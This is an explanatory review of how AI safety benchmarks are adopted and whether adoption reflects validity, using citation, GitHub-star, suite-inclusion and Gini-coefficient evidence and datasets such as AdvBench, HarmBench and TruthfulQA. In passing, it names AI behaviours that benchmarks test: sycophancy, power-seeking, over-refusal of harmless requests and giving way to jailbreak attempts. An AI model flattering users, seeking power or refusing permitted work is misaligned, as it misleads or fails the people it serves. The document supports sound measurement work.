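# Which AI safety benchmarks get adopted, and whether adoption tracks validity

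## What is a safety benchmark, and what do adoption and validity mean?

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an AI model behaves in a harmful or untrustworthy way. Many of them test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Outside research, developers cite the scores when they release a model, auditors use them to advise on deployment, and the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to run standardised evaluations, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*.

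*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only some benchmarks become widely used, and wide adoption does not show that a benchmark is valid. Comparing adoption with validity requires defining both, and researchers define each in several ways.

### From a harmful request to a percentage

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The dataset contains the test items, and the metric is a rule for scoring a model's answers as a single number.

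*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of open safety datasets, covers tests of social bias, toxic text, harmful advice, moral values, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power-seeking, and resistance to people who try to trick a model into misbehaving. Unlike tests of general ability, which the catalogue leaves out, safety tests can't be scored without a judgement about what counts as harm. Yu and colleagues observe that GPT-5 may do worse than GPT-2 on safety even though it knows more, since only GPT-5 could help someone design a weapon.

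Suppose a team wants to measure how readily chatbots help with fraud. It writes 200 requests, including one for a text message that impersonates a bank to collect card numbers. A script sends each request to the model being tested and stores the answer. The model refuses some requests, fulfills others, and sometimes declines but still explains how such scams usually work. Reading every answer by hand is slow, so the script passes each one to a judge model, a second language model with a written rubric for telling safe answers from unsafe ones. If the judge marks 30 of the 200 answers unsafe, the tested model has an unsafe rate of 15%.

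Now suppose 20 of the other answers declined the request but included some explanation. If the rubric fails only answers with usable criminal detail, these 20 pass and the rate stays at 15%. Under a rubric that counts any helpful explanation as a failure, the rate rises to 25%, although the model has not changed.

Real benchmarks can score the same answers very differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected answers from 13 open models to the requests in ForbiddenQuestions, a set of questions that AI companies' usage policies prohibit. They then scored those answers with the judges and rubrics of five benchmarks. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer marked 97% of the answers unsafe, while the scorer from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful details, marked about 12%. A score therefore depends on the judge and the rubric as well as the requests, so changing the judge creates a different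 test even if the benchmark keeps its name.

### Signs of adoption, and how each misleads

Adoption means use by people other than a benchmark's authors. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020), from software engineering, grades it on four levels: no use, use only in the paper that introduced the benchmark, use in the authors' other studies, and use in other people's studies. A benchmark's level is hard to determine because no central register records who uses it. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore rely on observable traces in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, their study of the uptake of safety benchmarks.

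Citations are the easiest sign of adoption to count, but a paper may cite a benchmark to criticise it, or list it as background and never run it. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) examined 1,169 citations of 81 papers that had released software-engineering datasets. Only 440 of the citations, about 38%, came from work that used the data. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (2019) found a similar pattern in a broader sample of citations from computer science and medicine, in which 58% gave background and 29% referred to a method, tool or dataset that the citing paper used.

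Citation counts also miss some users. *The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019) examined papers from a medical-imaging conference and found that 21.6% of those using public data credited it without a formal citation, for instance by a link in a footnote. None of these studies covers safety benchmarks, so their percentages may not apply there, but they do show that citation counts can both overstate and understate use.

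Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so citation density divides a paper's citation count by the number of days since it became public. A benchmark with 730 citations after two years has a density of 1 per day, while one with 180 citations after 90 days has a density of 2. Density does not account for when the citations were made, so a benchmark that was widely cited in its first year and then dropped can keep a respectable density for a long time. It also does not correct for the other influences that *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) lists, such as the publication venue, the size of the research community and fashions in the field.

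Many authors post their code on GitHub, a website for sharing software, where visitors can give a project a star. Stars are a weak sign of use because people also give them to bookmark a project, to signal approval to their followers or to support the maker, as Shen and Sood (2026) explain in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. Stars can also be bought. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 and found about six million stars that appeared to come from paid campaigns. Most of these stars promoted short-lived malware, but AI projects were prominent among the rest.

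Counting papers that report results on a benchmark comes closer to measuring its actual use, because the authors must have run something. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found 79 such papers for LIBERO, a popular test of robot control, in March 2026 alone. They also warn that authors choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to those. Public lists that link papers to datasets also have gaps. *Lessons from Deep Learning applied to Scholarly Information Extraction* (2022) describes a paper that used four datasets but appeared under only one of them on Papers with Code, a once-standard index. Two papers that name the same benchmark may also have run different code. When two testers working for Chu and colleagues ran into the same broken software, one rewrote the outdated commands and the other patched around them.

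An evaluation suite is a package of many benchmarks. Being included in one can bring a benchmark thousands of runs, but only a few editors choose what to include, and everyone who runs the whole suite runs that benchmark whether or not they wanted it. Practical limits also affect the choice. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) assembled 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and left out any that needed human graders or more than one turn of conversation.

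The remaining sign is a score in a release document, the report or "system card" that a developer publishes with a new model. A published score is good evidence that the developer ran the test, but a missing score is hard to interpret because an outsider usually cannot tell why it is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam on which several leading models already exceed 90%. Such an exam is saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models, but a developer might equally leave out a result because of cost or because it would hurt its marketing.

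### How closely two rankings agree

Studies of both adoption and validity lean on one statistic, the Spearman correlation. It compares two rankings and gives a number from -1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no overall tendency to rise or fall together) to 1 (the same order). Take five models that two safety tests rank as follows:

| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 | Difference | Difference squared |
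|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n models and no ties, the correlation is 1 - 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² - 1)). Here that is 1 - 24/120, or 0.8. The tests put the models in broadly the same order, but with two pairs of neighbours swapped.

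Five models are too few to prove much. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 match the first ranking at least this well, so chance would produce 0.8 or better about one time in fifteen. The statistic also does not measure the size of the gaps, so models A and B could differ by a tenth of a point or by forty points.

The same sum works for benchmarks as well as models. When Chu and colleagues ranked safety benchmarks by citations per day and again by GitHub stars per day, the two rankings correlated at only 0.47, so the choice of sign partly decides which benchmarks look popular. (How unequally use is spread is a separate matter, for which researchers use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.)

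### Four kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into four linked parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the score. In the invented fraud test, the phenomenon is willingness to help fraudsters, the task is answering 200 requests, the metric is the unsafe rate, and the claim might be that one chatbot is safer than another. A problem can arise in any of these parts. For example, Yu and colleagues describe a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Nobody has established that harm to users falls in proportion to the score, so the drop doesn't show that users now meet half as much harm.

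Convergent validity is agreement between tests of the same concept. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks rank the same models within one category of harm. The rankings correlated at 0.84 on average for fraud and 0.29 for privacy, so a model that does well on one privacy test may do badly on another. Low agreement does not show which test is at fault. As Desai and colleagues stress, the same word may mean different things in two tests, and the field has few validated tests, if any, that could settle the question.

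A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not closely track scores on tests of different concepts. In one question from BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer which of them is strong. The passage does not contain this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests, which suggests that BBQ accuracy partly measures reasoning.

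Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble real use. Most safety tests send a prompt straight to a bare model, while many products wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that splits a job into parts and passes them around. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models both ways. One type of scaffold lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average, but the effect differed between models. On the same questions about sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 16.8 points while Llama 4's rose 18.8, and the bare models' results would not have predicted either change. Many benchmarks also leave out longer conversations. Of those that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68% consist of single exchanges.

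### Reliability, tidy code and good documentation

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable but inaccurate. A judge model that marks every polite explanation as harmful has the same defect.

Reliability still matters, because a score that changes with incidental details cannot support fine comparisons. Desai and colleagues checked their model rankings against those of HELM, an established evaluation suite. The rankings correlated at 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks. They correlated at 0.25 on four others, probably because HELM includes worked examples before each question and their set-up did not.

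Studies of benchmark "quality" often measure code quality and documentation because these are easier to inspect than validity. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) grade benchmarks on 46 criteria. Fourteen concern design, including whether developers define the concept and consult experts. The others concern implementation, documentation and maintenance, such as whether developers provide code, a quick-start guide and a contact person. A benchmark could do well on most of this list and still measure the wrong thing. Chu and colleagues grade code with Pylint, a program that checks Python files for errors and poor style, and acknowledge that their field has no accepted way to score scientific quality at scale. If a study using this kind of measure finds no link between quality and adoption, the finding is about programming habits rather than validity.

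### Why a correlation with use does not show a cause

Researchers and developers could plausibly adopt a benchmark because of who made it, how easily others can run it, or how well it measures its subject. A correlation between one of these factors and adoption does not show that the factor caused the adoption.

Famous authors may attract citations because of their fame, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. They may also do better work, or have more students and collaborators who run their tests. Working code may be a result of adoption rather than a cause, since a benchmark with many users receives more bug reports and its authors have more reason to fix it.

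Heavy use can make a benchmark less valid. Jiang and colleagues audited five robot benchmarks and found that the most-reported ones failed the most checks. One check tests whether a claimed record beats the previous best by more than luck would allow. Less popular benchmarks did better on this check partly because fewer teams had competed on them, which left wider gaps between the scores.

A randomized experiment can test whether one thing causes another. Shen and Sood took 622 new software packages and picked 100 at random to receive GitHub stars from acquaintances. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of those packages. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads. They added few stars and the packages were brand new, so a larger campaign might still work, but the result is evidence against the idea that a few dozen extra stars attract users by themselves. In a comparable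 trial for benchmarks, researchers would repair a random half of a group of broken code repositories, then count how many people start running the benchmarks in each half.

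## How concentrated is the reuse of datasets across machine learning?

Machine-learning researchers usually test new methods on datasets that someone else built, and a small share of the available datasets gets most of this use. The fullest evidence comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), which traced dataset use from 2015 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released. It studied ordinary tasks such as face recognition and sentiment analysis rather than safety, so its results serve as a baseline for judging how unusual safety benchmarks are.

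### What Papers With Code recorded

Their data came from the Papers With Code website. Volunteers added tasks, datasets and results, and software then searched preprints by keyword for other papers that used the same datasets. In June 2021 the team downloaded records of 4,384 datasets and the 60,647 papers linked to them.

Keyword matching makes mistakes, because a paper can name a dataset several times without using it. The team therefore kept a use only if the paper and the dataset shared a task label. They also dropped datasets that nobody but their makers had used. For questions about tasks, they kept the 133 largest of the site's broad task categories. This left three overlapping sets of records:

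| Question | Datasets | Uses | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is use within a task? | 2,063 | 49,008 | 26,691 |
| How often do researchers borrow datasets from other tasks? | 960 | 33,034 | 20,747 |
| Which institutions made the datasets? | 1,933 | 43,140 | 26,535 |

Koch and colleagues checked the website's coverage by looking up 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences. The website listed 58.9% of them, but those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so most of the missing papers had few citations. This check can't detect cases where a listed paper used a dataset but nobody recorded it.

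### The Gini coefficient, worked through

For each task, the team calculated a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (papers use all datasets equally) to 1 (one dataset gets all the use). If n datasets have x₁, x₂, ... xₙ uses, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ - xⱼ| over every i and j) / (2 × n × total uses)

The top line adds up the gaps between datasets and counts each pair twice, which is why there is a 2 underneath. Suppose five datasets share 100 uses:

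| Dataset | Papers using it | Gaps to the datasets below it | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40, 50, 55, 55 | 200 |
| B | 20 | 10, 15, 15 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | | |

The gaps add up to 250, or 500 with each pair counted twice, so G = 500 / (2 × 5 × 100) = 0.50.

The formula gives values that are too low for small groups. If dataset A had all 100 uses, the result would be 0.80 instead of 1. Multiplying by n / (n - 1), here 5/4, corrects this and raises the example's value from 0.50 to 0.625. Koch and colleagues used the corrected version and left out tasks with fewer than 10 papers.

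The result also depends on which datasets a study includes. Adding five unused datasets to the example would raise the uncorrected figure from 0.50 to 0.75, even if researchers used the same datasets as before. Koch and colleagues counted only datasets used at least once in the task, so their Gini coefficients are hard to compare with those from studies with other rules.

### Rising concentration from 2015 to 2020

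By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60, slightly below the corrected figure in the example. The median had risen since 2015, but it could have done so simply because tasks had grown or aged. To allow for this, the team fitted a beta regression, a statistical model for outcomes between 0 and 1, to each task's Gini in each year:

Gini ~ year + task size + task age + field + (year × task size) + (year × field)

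"Field" is the task's area: computer vision, language processing or general methods, such as transferring what a model has learned from one job to another. The multiplied terms let the trend over time differ between large and small tasks and between fields. The statistical model also gives each task its own starting level, since some tasks are more concentrated than others in every year.

The predicted Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with task size and age held at their averages. The team found the same trend when they replaced the Gini with a measure of evenness based on entropy. Better coverage could have contributed to the rise, because the website listed 38.9% of leading-conference papers published in 2015 and 68.8% of those from 2020. But the listed papers always accounted for at least 86% of citations, which makes it less likely that better coverage produced the whole rise.

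The least certain result was that dataset use became concentrated more slowly in language tasks than in other fields. The difference was statistically significant among the 133 larger tasks but disappeared in the analysis of all 269 broad tasks, and the direction of the trend in language tasks depended on the choice of statistical model.

### Datasets that move between tasks

Researchers often use a dataset for a purpose its makers did not intend. ImageNet's makers built it for recognising and locating objects in photographs, and other researchers later used it to evaluate image generators. Only 7.49% of the image-generation papers on Papers With Code tested on data made for image generation.

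Koch and colleagues measured this movement with two proportions. The adoption proportion is the share of a task's dataset use that goes to datasets from other tasks. The creation proportion ignores how often anyone uses a dataset, and is the share of a task's different datasets that researchers made for that task. The medians were:

| Tasks | Adoption proportion | Creation proportion |
|---|---|---|
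| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

In the first row, most of the datasets used for a task were made for it, but papers mostly use the ones borrowed from other tasks. This can happen if researchers build new datasets that their colleagues then ignore. For example, a task might have eight datasets in use, five of them made for it, while most papers test on the other three.

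Language researchers borrowed datasets much less, and the team could only speculate about why. Language tasks had larger communities (a median of 76 dataset uses, against 55 elsewhere), which may have been coherent enough to produce and use their own data. But within language tasks, size was only weakly related to borrowing, with a correlation of -0.10 that could easily be due to chance. Text may also be easier to collect and label than images.

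Borrowing isn't necessarily a mistake. Some researchers add new labels to an old dataset to suit the new task, while others use it unchanged, and the website's records don't distinguish between the two. Unchanged reuse is more worrying for validity, because evidence that a dataset measures one thing well may not apply when it is used to measure another.

### Twelve institutions

More than half of the 43,140 uses in the institutional analysis were of datasets from twelve institutions, most of them Western. The Gini coefficient across institutions rose above 0.80 in the last years of the data. When the team relaxed their filter to include doubtful uses, for a total of 78,289, nine institutions accounted for half: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. The team credited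 each dataset to its last author's institution, so one very popular dataset could put an institution on this list.

Koch and colleagues suggest that a Matthew effect is at work. Researchers can show that a method is competitive by scoring well on a famous dataset, even when a less famous one would suit the problem better. Each new paper then makes the famous dataset and the institution that created it more famous. The counts are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, since rich institutions may also make better datasets.

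Official recognition does not reliably lead to wide reuse. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a review of research that uses data about students, found 286 uses of 172 open datasets across 204 papers. It lists one dataset that had won a prize in the field but had been used only once.

### A fifth of the datasets, half of the use

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time, so nearly half had barely been adopted.

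Among datasets of all ages, the most popular 10% in language and 5% in vision accounted for as many papers as all the rest combined. To remove the advantage of age, Ott and colleagues looked separately at datasets with first results in 2018. In this group, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision accounted for as many papers as the rest. Age therefore seems to explain part of the inequality, but the number of papers still varied widely among datasets that started in the same year.

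The team also compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular. Of the popular datasets, 35% had launched with their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Popular datasets also covered more kinds of task (a median of two, compared with one) and more often came from a leading company or university. Whether a dataset came from a competition made no difference. These findings are tentative because the team made seven comparisons using only 40 datasets. The finding about kinds of task is also partly circular, because the count includes tasks that later users found for a dataset, and more users have more chances to find new tasks.

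Ott and colleagues were less confident than their predecessors that the data were complete. They read 365 papers that cited a sample of 20 datasets and found 14 with a record-breaking result that belonged on Papers With Code. From this sample, they estimated that the website held about a third of all such results. The two coverage estimates are compatible, since a website can list most of the important papers and still lack many of their scores.

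### Shared yardsticks and lock-in

Neither study measured validity. High concentration could mean that researchers have settled on the best datasets or that they are stuck with bad ones.

Researchers have good reasons to share datasets. Two methods tested on the same data are easier to compare, and a university without money for data collection can use what a richer institution has paid for. Some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, is available to only a few organisations. Heavy use can also expose a dataset's faults, because more people look at it.

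Research on satellite images shows what happens with too little sharing. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, found that 152 papers had used 401 different benchmarks. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations, and 35% of papers with usable data had used none of the top ten. The number of benchmarks that appeared in a single paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. As a result, nobody can say which model is best. (AI developers' choice of safety tests in 2025 was fragmented too.)

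The Gini coefficient in this field was 0.51, not far below the median that Koch and colleagues found for 2020. It measures how unequally use is spread across datasets, not how often two papers can be compared. It can be fairly high when a few benchmarks have a dozen users and hundreds have one, even if most papers have no benchmark in common.

Using the same dataset does not guarantee comparable results either. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported scores for the same model on the same benchmark under the same broad procedure. The scores were close in most cases, but in 47 they differed by 5 points or more. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, one model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* that papers on recommendation software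 may use different versions of a dataset or split it differently into training and test portions.

The case against concentration is strongest where a popular dataset has known faults. Koch and colleagues note that many of the eight main datasets in face-recognition research contained large racial and gender biases while police were already using the technology. Two of the eight had been retracted by the time of the study, one after a dispute about privacy. Four had been funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and those four accounted for about a third of use. A funder's interests can affect what a dataset includes and whose privacy its makers protect, though they don't make the dataset inaccurate.

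Later work supports this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes Kraft, Simon and Schimmler's analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, which found that elite Western institutions had made most of the popular ones and that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. According to *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), even papers that check earlier findings rely heavily on the same MovieLens, Amazon and LastFM data, so a finding can pass repeated checks without anyone learning whether it holds on other datasets.

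### After Papers With Code

Researchers can't simply extend these studies to the present, because their source, Papers With Code, no longer exists. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that the site disappeared in mid-2025 and that some of its benchmark tables and links are not fully recoverable. Much of the rest survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds records of about 576,000 papers and 15,000 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to re-examine past dataset use, but not to follow current use.

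In May 2026 an employee of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, revived Papers with Code. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that the site had about 3,000 evaluation results, starting with models that Hugging Face's own software supports. A larger alternative is the collection behind *AgentExpt* (2025), a tool that recommends datasets to researchers. The collection links 108,825 papers to 68,316 datasets, with an average of about three datasets per paper. *AgentExpt* reports that researchers keep returning to established datasets, but it does not calculate a Gini coefficient.

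Cohen and Marcireau (2026), in *LAND*, examined 423 datasets for neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and chips modelled on the nervous system. The Gini coefficient of yearly citations reached 0.65 in 2025, its highest value so far. They used citations as a proxy for use. They also included datasets that nobody cited that year, which makes the figure higher than it would be under the method of Koch and colleagues.

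### Benchmarks for language models

The closest thing to an update for today's AI models is *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* by Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025). They took a registry of 248 language-model benchmarks and gave each an "authority" score:

authority = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

They then divided each score equally among the institutions behind the benchmark. Three of the 424 institutions held nearly half of the total, and the top one held 31%. By comparison, the top model maker produced about 17% of models.

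This is weaker evidence of concentrated use than it appears. Because of the logarithm, a benchmark with 10,000 citations counts only about twice as much as one with 100. An institution therefore gains more from helping to make many benchmarks than from making one that everybody uses. Cebrian and colleagues also asked a language model to supply the benchmark authors' institutions, and they report two very different Gini coefficients for authority, 0.89 in the main text and 0.675 in a table of robustness checks. They found no significant change in concentration over time, whereas Koch and colleagues found a rise up to 2020.

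In a simulation of possible causes, each newcomer to a research community either published a new benchmark or picked an existing one. The simulation assumed a Matthew effect by giving popular benchmarks a more than proportional advantage. One benchmark came to dominate when almost no new ones were published. A small flow of new benchmarks prevented this, but making researchers avoid overused ones had little effect.

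*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) counted 14,767 papers that introduced or updated evaluation resources between January 2022 and August 2026, or about 260 a month. No single benchmark dominates *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a public repository of evaluation results. The most-run benchmark accounts for 3.5% of runs, and the top 25, none of which is mainly a safety test, together account for about a quarter. Six of the leading benchmarks have almost identical run counts, between 4,574 and 4,662, which suggests that people ran them as a set.

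## Which safety datasets do researchers reuse and cite?

Safety researchers cite a few datasets far more than the rest, as researchers do elsewhere in machine learning. Evaluation suites differ much more in which datasets they include, and two teams that name the same dataset may run different parts of it or score it differently. The evidence comes from catalogues, the contents of suites and citation counts, which measure use less directly than the paper-by-paper records that Koch and colleagues had.

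### A census of 144 datasets

The SafetyPrompts catalogue is the most careful count of available safety datasets. Röttger and colleagues began in January 2024 with 44 datasets they already knew. They put the list on a website, advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and added 51 datasets that others suggested. They then found another 49 by searching the papers behind those 95 for references to more datasets, and repeating the search with each new find. They included only text datasets that anyone can download.

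The team rejected an ordinary keyword search because it returns thousands of results and still misses tests of bias or toxicity whose authors never use the word "safety". Their own method favours datasets that people already discuss or cite, so the census probably understates how many datasets go unused.

| Year of release | New datasets |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2022 | 17 |
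| 2023 | 43 |
| 2024 (to 17 December) | 59 |

About 70% of the datasets came out in 2023 or 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. Fourteen of the 25 datasets from 2018 to 2021 tested for social bias, while later ones cover a wider range of harms. The datasets range in size from 40 handwritten prompts about hate speech to 21.5 million multiple-choice questions about values. Researchers made 112 of the 144 datasets purely for evaluation.

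A newer catalogue, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), lists 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. New releases peaked at 57 in 2023, fell by 18% in 2024 and fell more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests that the field is starting to consolidate. SafetyPrompts gives a different picture of growth, and its figures for 2024 are more reliable because two people checked each candidate and outsiders could point out omissions. Solanke is the sole author of *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, and the paper describes no check by a second person. The apparent decline could mean that the catalogue is missing newer benchmarks.

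Universities and non-profit organisations produced 69 of the SafetyPrompts datasets (47.9%) without a co-author from industry. Companies produced 30 (20.8%) alone, and mixed teams produced the other 45. The authors came from 156 organisations, of which 101 contributed to only one dataset. Those that contributed most often were:

| Organisation | Datasets with at least one of its authors |
|---|---|
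| Stanford University | 15 |
| Allen Institute for AI (a non-profit) | 15 |
| UC Berkeley | 14 |
| University of Washington | 13 |
| Meta | 13 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 12 |

Anthropic came second among companies, with nine datasets. A dataset with authors from both Stanford and Berkeley counts once for each, so these totals overlap. Sixteen of the twenty most prolific organisations are American. Of the other four, Bocconi University in Italy has the most datasets, with 11, but three of the census's four authors work there and would have known their colleagues' datasets when they drew up the first list.

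These figures show who makes datasets, so they also measure something different from the institutional shares that Koch and colleagues calculated. An organisation could make 15 datasets that hardly anyone uses.

### Datasets made from other datasets

Many new safety datasets contain old questions. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of the 43 datasets from 2023 reused existing data, compared with 34 of the 59 from 2024. Ten of those 34 consisted entirely of older material. QHarm, for instance, is a sample of questions from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022. The other 24 mixed old and new items. Some teams expand existing prompts with templates or a language model, and others adapt an English dataset to another language, as the names ArabicAdvBench, HindiXSTest and FrenchCrowSPairs indicate.

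Röttger and colleagues interpret this shift as a sign of a maturing field. Reuse saves work and lets researchers build on questions that others have already tried. It also makes citations a poor measure of how far a dataset's contents have spread. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench, a later and broader collection, both supplied material for newer benchmarks such as StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. Someone who runs one of the newer benchmarks may be testing a model on requests from the older ones without citing them. Shared items can also make two benchmarks' results agree, which a researcher could mistake for convergent validity.

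Reuse also spreads a dataset's flaws. Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, scored the similarity of every pair of requests in AdvBench. At a strict threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests were nearly identical to another one. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less repetition, with 16% of its items having a near-duplicate at the looser threshold, against 3.5% of a matching GSM8K sample. The comparison with mathematics is rough, since requests for help with crime may naturally share more wording, but that can't explain so many near-copies in AdvBench.

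Repeated requests in a dataset change what a score means. If 20 of 100 requests are slightly reworded versions of a question about how to hack into a government database, a model that has learned to refuse that question gains 20 points. Golchin and Wetter conclude that duplicates make models look safer than they are. However, a model that answered the repeated question would look less safe than it is. A new dataset sampled at random from AdvBench would probably contain some of the same repetition. Researchers do not always notice this problem. For example, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) justifies its use of AdvBench partly by calling the dataset's contents "diverse".

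Interviews give some idea of why people reuse datasets. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work on datasets for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Ten had reused existing data. Two said few datasets were available when they did their research. Another chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with them.

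The interviewees who reused data usually adopted its definition of harm as well. Two drew harmful instructions from AdvBench, and a third used BeaverTails, which sorts questions into 14 categories of harm. But one chose mostly requests about illegal acts because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 prompts about copyright from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels, so his results cannot be compared directly with results from the full set. The interviews help explain how such choices arise, but there were too few to show how common they are.

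### Nine suites, 26 datasets

Röttger and colleagues also checked which open safety datasets appeared in nine evaluation suites. Six were general suites: HELM Classic, HELM Instruct, the Open LLM Leaderboard, RewardBench, the Evaluation Harness and BIG-Bench. The other three, TrustLLM, HELM Safety and the LLM Safety Leaderboard, were specifically about safety. Together they used 26 datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. Six appeared in three or more:

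| Dataset | What it tests | Suites |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Whether a model repeats common misconceptions | 4 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Whether a model continues a piece of web text with toxic language | 3 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers to questions | 3 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 3 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests because they look harmful | 3 |
| DoNotAnswer | Whether a model refuses requests that it should not fulfil | 3 |

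Here too, the Gini coefficient depends on whether unused datasets count. Under the corrected formula, it is 0.28 among the 26 datasets that appeared in a suite, because none appeared in more than four suites. Including the other 118 datasets in the census, each with zero uses, raises it to about 0.87. The suites' editors left out most of the available datasets but did not strongly favour any one of those they included.

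Some of the differences between suites were unavoidable, because general suites have limited room for safety tests and some suites came out before many of the datasets existed. But even the suites devoted to safety differ. TrustLLM used 11 of the datasets, five of which appeared in no other suite. It covered social bias and harmful instructions, while the LLM Safety Leaderboard covered harmful instructions but not social bias. A model could therefore rank well for safety on one leaderboard and badly on another.

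### Citations and downloads

Citations are more concentrated. Solanke reports that AdvBench had more than 2,600 as of April 2026. In February 2026, Golchin and Wetter found on Google Scholar that more than 5,700 papers had cited AdvBench, HarmBench or one of their main derivatives, which include StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench. The 31 safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied averaged 30.6 citations each in November 2024. That count is older and excludes self-citations, but these differences are unlikely to explain why AdvBench's total is about 85 times the average.

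AdvBench's citation total is a poor estimate of how many people run it. The paper that introduced it is mainly about a method for attacking language models, so many researchers probably cite the paper for the method. AdvBench is also not among the six datasets that appear in three or more suites, so which datasets count as widely adopted depends heavily on the measure.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. In March 2026, Paper Digest, a website that ranks research papers, listed it as the most influential paper from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing. In the model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined, developers reported TruthfulQA more often than any other open safety dataset.

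Download figures add little evidence about how many researchers reuse a dataset. An undated copy of Hugging Face's *TruthfulQA* page, probably from around the end of 2024, shows about 27,100 downloads and 210 likes. But one person's script can download a file many times, and several copies of a dataset can split its total. Hugging Face's *advbench* page, for example, is for a duplicate of another user's upload.

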